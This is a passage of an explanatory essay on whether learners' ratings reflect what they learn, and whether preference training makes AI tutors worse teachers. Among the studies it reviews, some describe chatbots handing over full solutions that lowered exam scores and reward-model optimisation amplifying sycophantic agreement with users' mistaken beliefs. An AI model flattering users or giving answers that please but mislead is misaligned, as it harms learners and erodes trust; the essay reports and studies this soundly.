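The lessons also differed in difficulty and polish. Discussing a multiple-choice question for a minute or two is easier for students than spending five minutes on a physics problem they don't know how to solve, and the Harvard instructors had tried to make their lectures as fluent as possible. Neither team varied age, familiarity, difficulty or polish separately, so we can't tell which mattered. If difficulty was the reason, people might like an answer that lets them make a quick guess before the explanation, but dislike one that makes them struggle.

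In other trials, ratings hardly differed between groups. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, compared two versions of a workshop for psychology students in Australia. One group took part in a memory experiment and analysed their class's data, while the other heard about the experiment and analysed ready-made data. The first group averaged 3.72 out of 5 on a quiz and the second 3.43, but their ratings of the workshop were almost the same, at 4.77 and 4.71 out of 7. With only 39 students, the study could have missed a difference in ratings of half a point in either direction.

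*Using an ACTIVE teaching format versus a standard lecture format* describes a similar result among hospital residents (doctors in training). They scored 11 percentage points higher on tests after interactive lunchtime sessions than after lectures. They found the interactive sessions more engaging but did not feel they had learned more. This comparison is also fragile, because only four or five residents took the test after some of the lectures.

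In these four studies, students' ratings of a single lesson did not reliably show which method taught more, though they did not always favor the less effective one.

### Ratings after a whole course

Students might judge a method differently after a whole course of getting used to it. For *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* (2021), Park, Harlow and colleagues surveyed 4,257 students near the end of 25 introductory courses, mostly in science and engineering, at a large American university. Observers recorded what happened in each class at two-minute intervals, and the researchers used these records to sort the classes into 15 high-activity and ten low-activity ones. Students worked in groups during 26% of the intervals in the high-activity classes and 3% in the low-activity classes.

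In the high-activity classes, 67.5% of students agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in the low-activity classes. Poorly run group work does not seem to explain the gap. Students in the high-activity classes thought their instructors were better at running group activities, and when the researchers adjusted for that, the gap widened from 9.5 to about 12 percentage points. Instructors' ratings of their own skill at running these activities barely correlated with their students' ratings.

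Grades in the two types of class were similar after the researchers adjusted for differences between students, teachers and courses. They take this as a sign that students in the active classes underestimated their learning, but the courses covered different subjects and set different exams, and students were not randomly assigned to them. Grades are a noisy measure even within one course, and a B in chemistry does not represent the same amount of learning as a B in psychology. The survey therefore cannot show whether students in the high-activity classes learned more than the others, less, or the same amount. It shows only that they were less likely to feel they had learned a great deal, although two thirds of them still did.

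Other reports on whole courses are more favourable to active teaching. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette that overall course evaluations rose in every Harvard course he and his colleagues had converted to active teaching, though the article gives no figures. *Transforming a Large-Enrollment Neuroscience Course With Active Learning* found little or no difference in average ratings between a lecture version (119 evaluations) and an active version (113). The preference for lectures may therefore be strongest when the alternative is new, and people who rate a single answer from a model usually don't have a semester in which to change their minds.

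### Do students learn more from better-rated teachers?

Universities collect ratings at the end of most courses, and many use them to decide on hiring, pay and promotion. To test whether the ratings reflect learning, researchers look for a course split into many sections, each with its own teacher but all with the same syllabus and final exam. Students rate their teacher before the exam. The researchers then average the ratings and the exam scores within each section and calculate the correlation between the two averages across sections.

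In 1981 Peter Cohen combined 68 of these multi-section studies and found an average correlation of 0.43. He concluded that students do "a pretty good job of distinguishing among teachers" by how much they have learned. Hundreds of later publications cited his result in support of course evaluations.

A correlation can be turned into a count of pairs like the one used earlier for answers. If ratings and exam averages follow bell curves, the chance that the better-rated of two teachers also has the section with the higher exam average is

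$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

where *r* is the correlation. Cohen's 0.43 gives 64 pairs in 100. On this measure the ratings would be a modest but useful guide to learning.

Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, found a serious problem with that average. Cohen gave every study the same weight, although more than a third had ten sections or fewer. Each section supplies one data point, so a course with 300 students in ten sections provides only ten. With so few points, a correlation can take almost any value. Two 1953 studies of introductory psychology, each with five sections, gave correlations of 0.89 and −0.80.

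Small studies can also bias the average if journals prefer statistically significant results. With five sections, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. With ten sections the threshold is about 0.63, and with 100 it is about 0.20. A small study that reaches significance has therefore usually overestimated the true correlation by chance, and small studies that found little may never be published. Consistent with this, Uttl's team found that small studies tended to report large correlations, while large studies reported small ones or none.

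The team re-analysed Cohen's data and then compiled its own set of 97 studies. It estimated the correlation with and without a correction for the effect of small studies.

| Studies | Correlation | Pairs in 100 in which the better-rated teacher's section scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's original average | 0.43 | 64 |
| Cohen's data, corrected | 0.27 | 59 |
| All 97 studies, uncorrected | 0.23 | 57 |
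| All 97 studies, corrected | 0.12 | 54 |
| 34 studies that allow for earlier learning or ability, uncorrected | 0.16 | 55 |
| 34 studies that allow for earlier learning or ability, corrected | −0.06 | 48 |

The 34 studies in the last two rows matter because students in most of this research were not placed in sections at random. If stronger students gather in one section, its exam average will be high whoever teaches it, and students who are doing well may also rate their teacher more generously. For these 34 studies, the corrected correlation has a 95% confidence interval of −0.17 to 0.07, which shows no clear relation in either direction.

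Uttl's team states in its title that ratings and learning "are not related". This is a little stronger than its estimates support, since the corrected figure for all 97 studies is weakly positive, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.21. The correction also assumes that small and large studies differ mainly because of selective publication, but they may also differ in other ways. The three largest studies, with 190, 119 and 85 sections, all come from one 2007 paper on economics courses. Their correlations were 0.04, −0.26 and −0.09, compared with 0.21 in the next largest study, which had 82 sections. Ratings may track learning better in some courses than in others, and the average may hide this.

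Even the highest of these estimates would not show that students can recognise good teaching. Each student rates one teacher without seeing how another would have taught the same material, whereas a rater in preference training at least sees both answers. Uttl and colleagues also list other influences on students' ratings, such as the student's grades so far, the teacher's accent, and whether the course was compulsory.

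### What happens in later courses?

A final exam measures what students know at the end of a course, but teachers can raise scores without teaching much that lasts. So Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, followed students into their later courses at the United States Air Force Academy. Their data cover 10,534 students and 421 teachers between 2000 and 2007.

The academy is unusually well suited to such a study because it assigns students to teachers at random in its compulsory courses, and everyone in a course follows the same syllabus and takes the same exam. In mathematics, one teacher grades the same question for all students, so a lenient teacher can do little to raise the scores of their own class. Students also can't avoid the follow-on courses. Even a humanities student who had a poor teacher in first-semester calculus must still take second-semester calculus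 and six engineering courses.

Carrell and West estimated each calculus teacher's effect on students' results in the introductory course and, separately, in the later courses that build on it. Teachers whose students did well in the introductory course tended to get better ratings, but on average their students did worse in the later courses. Ratings were negatively correlated with teachers' effects on those later results. The teacher who ranked last for later results had the sixth-best ratings and the seventh-best results in the introductory course.

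Carrell and West think teaching to the test may be the reason. Teachers at the academy see the exam in advance, and time spent preparing students for it may raise scores without adding much lasting knowledge. Students whose teachers were less experienced or had no doctorate did better in the introductory course and worse later, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

In 2014 Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari reported a similar reversal at Bocconi University in Italy, where students were also assigned to teachers at random. Teachers whose students did better in later courses received worse ratings.

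These results show a negative relation, whereas Uttl's team found little or no relation. The findings are compatible because the multi-section studies compare ratings with an exam in the same course. At the Air Force Academy, ratings were positively related to results in the same course and negatively to later results. Students may have correctly noticed that a teacher was helping them with the exam, but not known what would help them a year later.

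The evidence for the reversal has several limits. The physicist Chad Orzel, in *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*, calls the negative correlation between teachers' effects on the first course and on later ones small, so many teachers must have done well on both or badly on both. The 2010 analysis also concentrates on calculus. In a 2008 version of the study, Carrell and West wrote that across all subjects, ratings were "poor predictors" of later results, which is closer to no relation than to a reversed one. They found that teachers' effects varied considerably between subjects.

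Later results may reflect more than what students remember from the first course. A demanding teacher might leave them with better study habits, and a disappointing grade might make them work harder the next time. Both would be useful effects, but neither would show that the teacher explained calculus better.

Random assignment also shows only that some teachers caused better later results than others, not that the traits students liked in a teacher caused worse results. If teachers are popular because they prepare students closely for the exam, imitating them could do harm. If they are popular because they are friendly, a more demanding teacher could copy the friendliness and get better ratings without hurting later results.

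## Do people prefer AI answers that teach them less?

Balepur and colleagues (2024), in *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"*, ran the most direct test of this question so far. They had students learn vocabulary with AI-written memory aids, then compared which aids students said were helpful with which helped them learn in fewer tries. The students' opinions of the aids were almost unrelated to how quickly they learned.

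The aids were keyword mnemonics, which link a hard word to a simpler one that sounds like it. For example, "benevolent", which means kind, sounds like "benefit", and a kind boss gives staff benefits. The researchers trained a Llama 2 model on 889 mnemonics from a website where people share them. They had it write two different mnemonics for each of 1,000 words that students learn for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school.

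Forty-five students studied the words in a flashcard app over three months. Each card showed a word, and the student typed its definition. After a wrong answer, the student saw one of the two mnemonics, rated it from 1 to 5, and saw the card again later in the session. After a right answer, the student saw both mnemonics and picked the one they thought would help them learn best, or called them equal. The app also counted how many tries each student needed.

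Balepur's team calls students' ratings and choices expressed preferences, because they record which mnemonic students say is better. The observed preference is for the mnemonic whose users needed fewer tries on average. The team collected 2,684 preferences of both kinds and checked how often the two kinds agreed, leaving out ties.

| Measures compared | Pairs of mnemonics | Pairs in agreement | Agreement | 95% interval |
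|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices and ratings | 80 | 54 | 0.675 | 0.57 to 0.77 |
| Ratings and learning | 73 | 37 | 0.507 | 0.39 to 0.62 |
| Choices and learning | 59 | 24 | 0.407 | 0.29 to 0.53 |

Students' choices and ratings agreed moderately well. Their ratings matched learning about as often as chance would, and their choices seem to have matched it less often, but 59 pairs are too few to show that. Random choices would match learning in 29.5 pairs on average, and about one time in five they would land at least as far from that average, in either direction, as the students' choices did. The study suggests that students' choices are a poor guide to learning. It doesn't show that students prefer mnemonics that teach them less, but it can't rule that out either.

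The observed preferences are also noisy. Each pair had only 3.6 preferences on average, counting all kinds, so the label for "learned faster" often depended on very few students. This noise moves agreement towards 50%. If students' choices identified the better mnemonic 70% of the time and the count of tries identified it 65% of the time, the two would agree in only 56% of pairs. That figure is within the interval for ratings and slightly above the interval for choices, so students may have judged a little better than the raw agreement suggests.

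The researchers also checked whether each student's rating of a mnemonic predicted how many tries that student later needed. If the ratings were useful, higher ratings would go with fewer tries, giving a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.06. If the formula used earlier for teachers' ratings roughly holds here, the higher-rated of two mnemonics would lead to fewer tries about 52 times in 100. But this correlation includes both easy and hard words, and a hard word may take several tries even with a good mnemonic.

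Counting tries within a session measures short-term learning. The students might have remembered some of the slower mnemonics better a week later, but the study has no data on that.

### Training on both kinds of preference

Balepur's team wanted mnemonics that students liked and that worked, so they combined the two kinds of preference in a Bayesian model. A Bayesian model starts from a rough guess about each unknown quantity and updates it with data. The team gave each mnemonic a hidden effectiveness θ between 0 and 1, and estimated the values that best explain the ratings, choices and tries together.

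For learning, the chance *p* of getting the word right on any one try depends on θ, and the chance of needing exactly *t* tries is

$$P(t) = p\,(1-p)^{t-1}, \qquad p = \sigma(a\theta + b)$$

where σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model, and the data determine *a* and *b*. A mnemonic with *p* = 0.5 takes two tries on average, and one with *p* = 0.8 takes 1.25. For choices, the team used a version of Bradley–Terry that allows ties:

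$$P(\text{student picks } A) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B + \tau}$$

Here *p*_A and *p*_B also depend on the two mnemonics' effectiveness, and a larger τ makes ties more likely. Ratings enter the model in a similar way. In each pair, the mnemonic with the higher θ became the "chosen" answer for direct preference optimisation.

The method assumes that one hidden quality affects both what students like and what they learn. If the two are unrelated, a single number can't represent both. The combined label usually matched students' choices, favoring the same mnemonic in 80% of the 348 pairs where they had picked a winner. The other preferences mattered more where students had not picked one, settling 117 ties and supplying labels for 12 pairs without a choice.

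To test the result, the researchers had GPT-4 compare mnemonics for 500 new words. It preferred the newly trained model's mnemonic for 29% of the words and the starting model's for 18%, with the rest tied. The new model also beat one trained on students' choices alone, by 28% to 18%. But when the researchers trained both kinds of model on the same pairs, neither was clearly better, so the gain seems to have come from having more pairs.

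GPT-4 had agreed with students' choices on 80% of an earlier set of mnemonic pairs, so its verdicts are an estimate of which mnemonic students would pick. Two experts on mnemonics also judged a sample for qualities such as clarity. No students studied with the new model's mnemonics, so nobody knows whether the training made them better for learning. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one of the three measures they used in training, and they released their data for further research.

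They also give a reason not to train only on how much students learn. A mnemonic can work because it is bizarre or offensive, and students' ratings help filter out inappropriate ones.

### Four kinds of assistant

Students in the mnemonic study couldn't ask the model questions or argue with it. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested whole conversations. They randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students at European universities, to one of four chatbots:

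- a plain chatbot that gave one complete answer
- one that asked users to explain its answer back in their own words and corrected them
- one that offered counterarguments and common misconceptions for users to respond to
- one that gave hints and held back the solution until users had tried the problem

The last three belonged to a system called Deep3, which the researchers designed after interviewing students. Participants spent 6 to 8 minutes learning an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes on a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their own understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question. A researcher graded their answers.

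People with the plain chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5. They scored 1.90 out of 3 on the concept and 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle, the lowest averages of the four groups. The group that explained answers back rated its understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored 2.36 on the concept. The hint group did best on the puzzle, scoring 1.14 standard deviations higher than the plain chatbot group.

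Only the advantage of hints over the plain chatbot on the puzzle is statistically strong (p = 0.002). With about 21 people per group, the true size of that advantage could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 SD. The other two designs also scored about 0.7 SD higher than the plain chatbot on the puzzle, but those differences were not significant. Scores on the concept did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.16), and even the explain-back group's lead over the plain group could be due to chance (p = 0.07 after correcting for several comparisons).

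The evidence of overconfidence is weaker still. A rating of 4.65 out of 5 can't be compared directly with a score of 1.90 out of 3, because the scales measure different things and a strict marker can give a low score to someone who understands the idea fairly well. Comparing groups avoids this problem, but the plain group rated its understanding of the concept only 0.33 points higher than the explain-back group did, and it's unclear whether that difference is significant. The figures under "understanding" in the paper's questionnaire results are almost the same as those for the graded answers, so they don't seem to measure what participants believed.

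Participants also rated how much they trusted their chatbot and how good it was to use. Neither rating differed significantly between the four groups, so a developer relying on these ratings would have had no good reason to prefer either hints or complete answers.

Hints may not fully explain the better scores. The three Deep3 chatbots also wrote shorter replies and could produce summaries and quizzes, while the plain one could not. Self-testing helps people remember, so the quizzes may have contributed. Participants also answered the question about the puzzle right after working on it with the chatbot, so their scores may partly reflect how much progress they had made with its help. The researchers did not test anyone later.

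### Practice with and without guardrails

The Turkish high-school trial described earlier was much larger (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, also covers what students who used the plain GPT-4 chatbot or the GPT-4 version that gave hints believed about their own learning.

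In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised and then took an exam on very similar problems. Straight after the exam, they answered a short survey. The table shows how each chatbot group differed from the control group.

| | Plain chatbot | Hint version |
|---|---|---|
| Practice score, with help | +0.48 SD* | +1.26 SD* |
| Exam score, without help | −0.19 SD* | −0.01 SD |
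| "How much do you think you learned?" | −0.08 | +0.07 |
| How well they thought they did on the exam | −0.02 | +0.13* |
| How useful they found the practice | +0.11 | +0.27* |
| Exam time they would give up to have the AI's help | +2.2 minutes* | +3.7 minutes* |

An asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5% level. Survey answers without units are on a scale roughly comparable to standard deviations of opinion.

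Students who used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower on the exam than the control group, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They did not report learning significantly less than the control group, and they thought they had done about as well on the exam. Students who used the hint version thought they had done better than the control group, although they had not. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were too optimistic about both tools.

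This is well supported for the hint version. For the plain chatbot, the survey is imprecise. The 95% interval for perceived learning is about −0.24 to 0.08, so these students may have sensed a loss nearly as large as the real one, or none at all.

Students rated the hint version of the chatbot higher than the plain version, and those who used it also did better on the exam than those who used the plain one. The ratings would have helped someone choose the better chatbot, but would have misled someone deciding whether to introduce one at all, because neither version improved exam scores. However, each student used only one version, and the researchers did not test whether the difference in ratings was larger than expected by chance.

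The usefulness ratings rose with the practice scores, and both were lowest in the control group and highest in the hint group. This fits Krasnoff and Overkott's finding that people judge a study method by how well they are doing at the time. Three groups are too few to prove that students judge a tutor this way, but if they do, they will like one that helps them succeed in practice, whether or not they can manage without it. The question about giving up exam time measures help with performance more directly, since a student might want the chatbot during an exam because they haven't learned the material.

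Students used the two versions differently. In three of the four sessions, over 60% of first messages to the plain chatbot asked for the answer or copied in the question. The chatbot usually gave the answer, which is an example of answer handover, where a tutor gives the solution or leaves only a trivial step. Students with the hint version sent more messages, and by the last session their most common first message was an attempted answer.

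The plain chatbot also made mistakes. It was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it each practice problem ten times. The hint version had the teachers' solutions in its instructions, so the two differed in accuracy as well as in how much they gave away. But the plain chatbot's errors of logic lowered practice scores without significantly affecting scores on the matching exam questions. The researchers take this as a sign that students were copying without following the reasoning. If so, a more accurate chatbot would improve the homework students hand in but might not help them on the exam.

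The exam followed practice within the same session, so the trial did not measure retention. The trial also took place at one school in 2023, when chatbots were new to most students. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the tool they tested used "fairly simple prompt engineering", and more work is needed on long-term learning.

### When almost everyone says "helpful"

Products often ask users whether an answer was helpful without showing them another answer to compare it with. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2025) collected such ratings from college students training to be tutors. In short online lessons, the trainees read about a situation, such as a pupil making a mistake, and wrote what they would say. They could then ask GPT-3.5 for feedback. If a trainee wrote that they could see a mistake in the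 first step, the feedback might suggest looking at that step together with the pupil instead.

The feedback was rated 332 times, 312 of them (94%) as helpful. Trainees who received it scored 0.10 SD higher (95% CI 0.01 to 0.19) on an end-of-lesson test than those who did not. But the trainees who received feedback had chosen to ask for it, and people who seek help may do better anyway.

The researchers had also randomized who could ask for feedback, which allows a fairer comparison. After adjusting for how likely each trainee was to ask, access to feedback made no significant difference to scores (−0.08 SD, 95% CI −0.17 to 0.01). About a third of the lessons completed with access involved no feedback, because trainees didn't want it or the system failed, so this comparison would understate any benefit. After adjusting for who tended to ask, the team found significant gains of about 0.3 SD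 in each of two of the seven lessons. But in a lesson on reacting to errors, trainees without access averaged 73% on the test, while those who used the feedback averaged 64%.

That comparison isn't entirely fair either, since the researchers gave everyone access in certain lessons for some periods. GPT-4o also marked the written answers on the test, and trainees who had received feedback wrote longer ones. Thomas and colleagues concede that some trainees may have reused the chatbot's wording. They estimate that the true benefit is small and may depend on the lesson.

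A 94% approval rate is consistent with a small benefit. Feedback can be helpful without changing a test score much, and trainees who had asked for it may have been inclined to like it. Ratings this uniform are of little use for improving a model, because two answers will usually get the same rating even if one taught more. Rating was also optional, and there were only 332 ratings for 568 lessons with feedback, so indifferent trainees may have skipped the question.

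### Do people notice that they have learned less?

Several studies suggest that people who learn with AI are too sure of themselves. Microsoft's (2025) review of generative AI and learning cites research in which students overestimated how well they had mastered a skill. *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, a paper on AI and student writing, describes an experiment in which undergraduates using ChatGPT reported becoming more mentally engaged but scored lower on a test than students who used traditional methods.

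Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun found that people can also notice when they learn less. They ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants, according to the abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). Participants researched a topic using either an AI summary or ordinary web links, then wrote advice on it for a friend. In some experiments, both groups had access to the same facts.

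*Chatbots may make learning feel easy* (Science News Explores) reports that people who used AI wrote less informative advice and that their own accounts also suggested shallower knowledge. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 people who rated the advice without knowing how its writer had researched it found the AI-based advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy.

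In these experiments, perceived learning agreed with the other evidence, possibly because participants judged their learning after writing the advice. By then they had tried to explain the topic, which tends to reveal gaps in understanding. They might have felt they had learned more if asked right after reading the summary. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Turkish students had just taken an exam when they answered their survey. But students can't tell from an exam without marks how they compare with other classes, and the problems may have felt hard to everyone.

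The advice people write is also not a direct measure of what they know. People who cared less about the task may have written less even if they knew as much, and Science News Explores notes that AI users were less invested in what they wrote. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* adds that participants were paid the same however good their advice was, and that the early experiments used hypothetical situations.

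People may notice that they learned less from an answer and still prefer it. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad describes the appeal of asking a question, getting a polished answer and moving on. Someone who wants to know which plant food to buy may be happy to learn less if it takes a tenth of the time, and their rating would reflect that satisfaction.

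### A tutor that students liked and learned more from

In an undergraduate physics course at Harvard, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an active-learning class with an AI tutor they had built for the course. They based the tutor's design on research on teaching. According to *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, a 2026 paper on school physics, students who used the tutor learned more in less time and reported more engagement and motivation. Students were randomly assigned to the two methods, so differences between the students are unlikely to explain the result.

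Kelly Miller, one of the researchers, calls the result "shocking" in the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) because the course was already "very, very well taught". The class was a stronger baseline than the textbooks and notes in the Turkish trial. The researchers see the tutor mainly as a way to introduce new material, leaving class time for harder problems and group work.

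The trial shows that AI teaching can be both effective and popular, but popularity also depends on what the tutor is compared with. Kestin and Miller also worked on the 2019 Harvard experiment, in which students rated active classes lower than smooth lectures. If students felt the same way about this course, the tutor did not have to be very appealing to seem more engaging than the class. A harder test of whether students like being taught would compare the tutor with a chatbot that simply solves the problems. Engagement and motivation also differ from perceived learning.

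### What separates the cases?

One difference is whether the AI or the person does the work that the test later requires. The plain chatbot in Turkey solved problems that students then had to solve alone. AI summaries found and connected facts for Melumad and Yun's participants, who then needed those facts to give advice. The Deep3 hints left the next step in the puzzle to the user. In these three cases, people did worse when the AI did more of the work for them.

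*Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) may help explain why confidence does not fall when people learn less. It analyses 397 conversations in which 152 people in the United States and India discussed political issues with a chatbot. The chatbot helped people reason through news articles without giving them the answers to a quiz they took before and after the conversation.

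People's confidence rose more when explanation made up more of the chatbot's text. Only part of this increase was associated with signs of reflection in their own messages. Gains in knowledge, however, were linked to explanations only through the user's own mental effort, which the researchers measured by counting words that express reasoning, doubt or certainty. Once they accounted for that effort, adding a direct link from explanation to knowledge did not improve their model (p = 0.52).

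A good explanation may therefore make people more confident even if they do little with it, but teach them only if they work with it. The evidence is indirect. The researchers did not randomly vary how much the chatbot explained, word counts are a crude measure of thinking, and failing to find a direct link does not prove there is none.

People seem to like having to do the work more when they succeed at it. The Harvard students who disliked active classes described frustration and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. The Turkish students with the hint version solved far more practice problems than anyone else, and they valued the tool most. In the Deep3 study, the hint group rated the puzzle's workload lowest of the four groups, though the differences between groups were not significant. A tutor that lets people struggle and fail may get poor ratings even if they learn from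 it, while one that helps them succeed at each step can be as popular as one that gives the answer.

The studies also asked different questions, and the same person could answer "How much did you learn?", "Was this helpful?" and "Which would help you learn best?" differently. Only the mnemonic study compared two answers to the same prompt, as preference training does. In most of the others, each person rated one tool without having tried the alternative. The Turkish students' good opinion of hints therefore does not show that they would have picked a hint over a full solution if shown both. They also formed that opinion after using the hints to solve problems. A paid rater reads the two answers without using the hint to solve anything, and sees that only the full solution solves the problem.

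## Does preference training pass the gap on to the model?

The argument that preference training makes models worse teachers has four steps:

1. Raters favour answers that are easy to take in, whether or not they teach more.
2. A reward model trained on those ratings learns to score ease.
3. Optimising against that score makes the model favour easy answers more strongly than the raters did.
4. People who study with the trained model learn less as a result.

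Researchers have tested the first three steps with language models, though mostly on tasks other than teaching. Nobody has tested the fourth directly, and it doesn't follow from the others, because an easy answer can also be a good one.

### A numerical model

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to the same question and the user sees only the one with the highest rating. Developers call this best-of-N selection. It is a simple stand-in for training, since both shift a model towards highly rated answers. Each answer is scored on its rating, its fluency and its teaching value, which is how much it would improve a learner's result on a later test. All three scores are measured in standard deviations from the average answer.

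If ratings follow a bell curve, the highest of 16 is on average 1.77 SD above the mean. The gain in teaching value is that figure times the correlation ρ between ratings and teaching value:

$$\text{gain in teaching value} = \rho \times 1.77$$

If ratings have a correlation of 0.2 with teaching value, selection raises teaching value by 0.35 SD. With a correlation of zero, selection leaves teaching value unchanged, and with −0.2 it lowers it by 0.35 SD. If ratings also have a correlation of 0.8 with fluency, the same selection raises fluency by 1.41 SD. Users would then notice that the answers read much better, whether or not they taught better.

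These standard deviations measure the spread among answers, not among students. If the answers to a question differ so little in what they teach that one SD of teaching value changes a student's test score by only 0.1 SD, then the gain or loss of 0.35 SD in teaching value changes the score by 0.035 SD.

In this model, when the correlation is weak but positive, choosing from more answers always increases the gain in teaching, which reaches 0.57 SD with 256 answers. But the correlation is an average over all answers, and making the easiest ones even easier may make them teach less. Clarifying a muddled explanation helps the learner, but making a clear one so easy that the learner has nothing left to do takes away the practice.

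Suppose, for example, that answers with rating *R* have an average teaching value of

$$0.2R - 0.1(R^2 - 1)$$

Teaching value now rises with the rating up to one standard deviation above average, then falls. The overall correlation is still 0.2, so a study of ordinary answers would find the same weak positive link as before.

| Answers to choose from | Change in fluency | Change in teaching value, straight line | Change in teaching value, curve |
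|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.82 SD | +0.21 SD | +0.15 SD |
| 16 | +1.41 SD | +0.35 SD | +0.11 SD |
| 64 | +1.87 SD | +0.47 SD | 0.00 SD |
| 256 | +2.26 SD | +0.57 SD | −0.15 SD |

With this invented curve, a little selection helps, more loses the gain, and a lot does harm, while fluency rises throughout. Nobody has measured the real curve. A developer who found a weak positive correlation in rating data would still have to check what people learn from the trained model's answers.

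### Does training amplify what raters like?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the effect of selection for any measurable property of an answer. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) If *g* is the property, best-of-N selection changes its average by

$$N \,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(g,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

where *U* is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities rise together. With two answers to choose from, every answer counts according to its rank. With 16, an answer in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.5 to the power 15, or about 0.00003, while one that beats 99% of the others has a weight of 0.86. Strong selection therefore depends almost entirely on what the highest-scoring answers are like. Shapira and colleagues show that in reinforcement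 learning, too, a few rare answers with very high scores can reverse the direction of the change.

Their experiments concern sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They took factual questions and added remarks in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. In roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the replies that agreed scored higher on average.

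The team then had a model answer the same prompts and kept the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets. Selecting from larger sets increased agreement where the reward model had scored agreement higher, and reduced it where the reward model had scored correction higher. This is good evidence that optimisation amplifies a bias in the scores in either direction. If reward models scored good hints above full solutions, the same process would make a model give more hints.

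Raters can prefer full solutions in most comparisons without the solutions scoring higher than hints on average. Suppose they choose a full solution over each of nine ordinary hints 60% of the time, but over a tenth, excellent hint only 1% of the time. They then prefer the solution in 54% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, the solution scores 0.4 points above each ordinary hint and 4.6 points below the excellent one, so the average hint scores slightly higher than the solution. A few excellent hints could therefore offset a mild preference for full solutions.

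Training also changes a behavior little if the starting model almost always or almost never shows it. In the team's formula for reinforcement learning, the change scales with *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the starting model's answers that have the property. This product is 0.25 for a model that gives hints half the time and about 0.01 for one that gives them 1% of the time. If a model rarely gave hints before anyone rated its answers, the ratings can hardly be the main reason it rarely gives them afterward.

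Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to favour a reply that shares it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, students who rate their own tutor would pass on more of the bias than hired raters would.

### Do people pick the help that works?

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether ratings and reward models identify the more useful of two answers. Balepur also led the mnemonic study. This time, 126 people answered 300 questions, half mathematics word problems and half trivia questions that required several facts. A language model wrote two plans for each question, listing the steps to take without revealing any answers.

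Most participants first saw both plans and chose the one they expected to help them answer more accurately and quickly. Everyone then followed one of the two, picked at random. They had three minutes and could use a calculator or a web search. The team collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 uses of the 600 plans.

No one could use both plans for a question, because they would already know the answer the second time. The researchers therefore had to separate the quality of a plan from the skill of the people who happened to get it. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which sets the chance of a correct first answer at

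$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\gamma(\theta - \beta)\big)$$

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply the question separates strong from weak solvers. A similar formula covers the time taken. If a question has two plans, the one with the lower β is more useful.

| Who or what chose between the plans | Chose the more useful plan, mathematics | Chose the more useful plan, trivia |
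|---|---|---|
| Majority of users | 52% | 56% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 59% | 56% |
| Six reward models | 51% to 60% | 51% to 53% |

Guessing would give 50%. With 150 pairs in each subject, chance can move a figure by about eight points either way, so the users' choices are consistent with either no relation to usefulness or a weak positive one. The formula used earlier for teachers' ratings converts 52% in mathematics to a correlation of about 0.06 and 56% in trivia to about 0.18. In the straight-line model, picking the best-rated of 16 plans would then raise usefulness by 0.11 SD in mathematics and 0.31 SD in trivia. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because each plan was used only eight or nine times on average, which makes the labels noisy, as in the mnemonic study.

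People did no better with the plan they had chosen than with the one they had turned down. This rules out the explanation that different people need different plans and each person knows which one suits them.

In mathematics, users' choices matched the faster plan in 61% of pairs but the more accurate plan in only 50%, no better than chance. One problem asked how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game if she scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-pointers in each. One plan calculated the season's total points from three-pointers before dividing by the number of games, while the other worked out a single game. Most people preferred the season plan, perhaps because it was more familiar. Only 30% of those who used it got the answer right the first time, compared with 100% of those who used the single-game plan.

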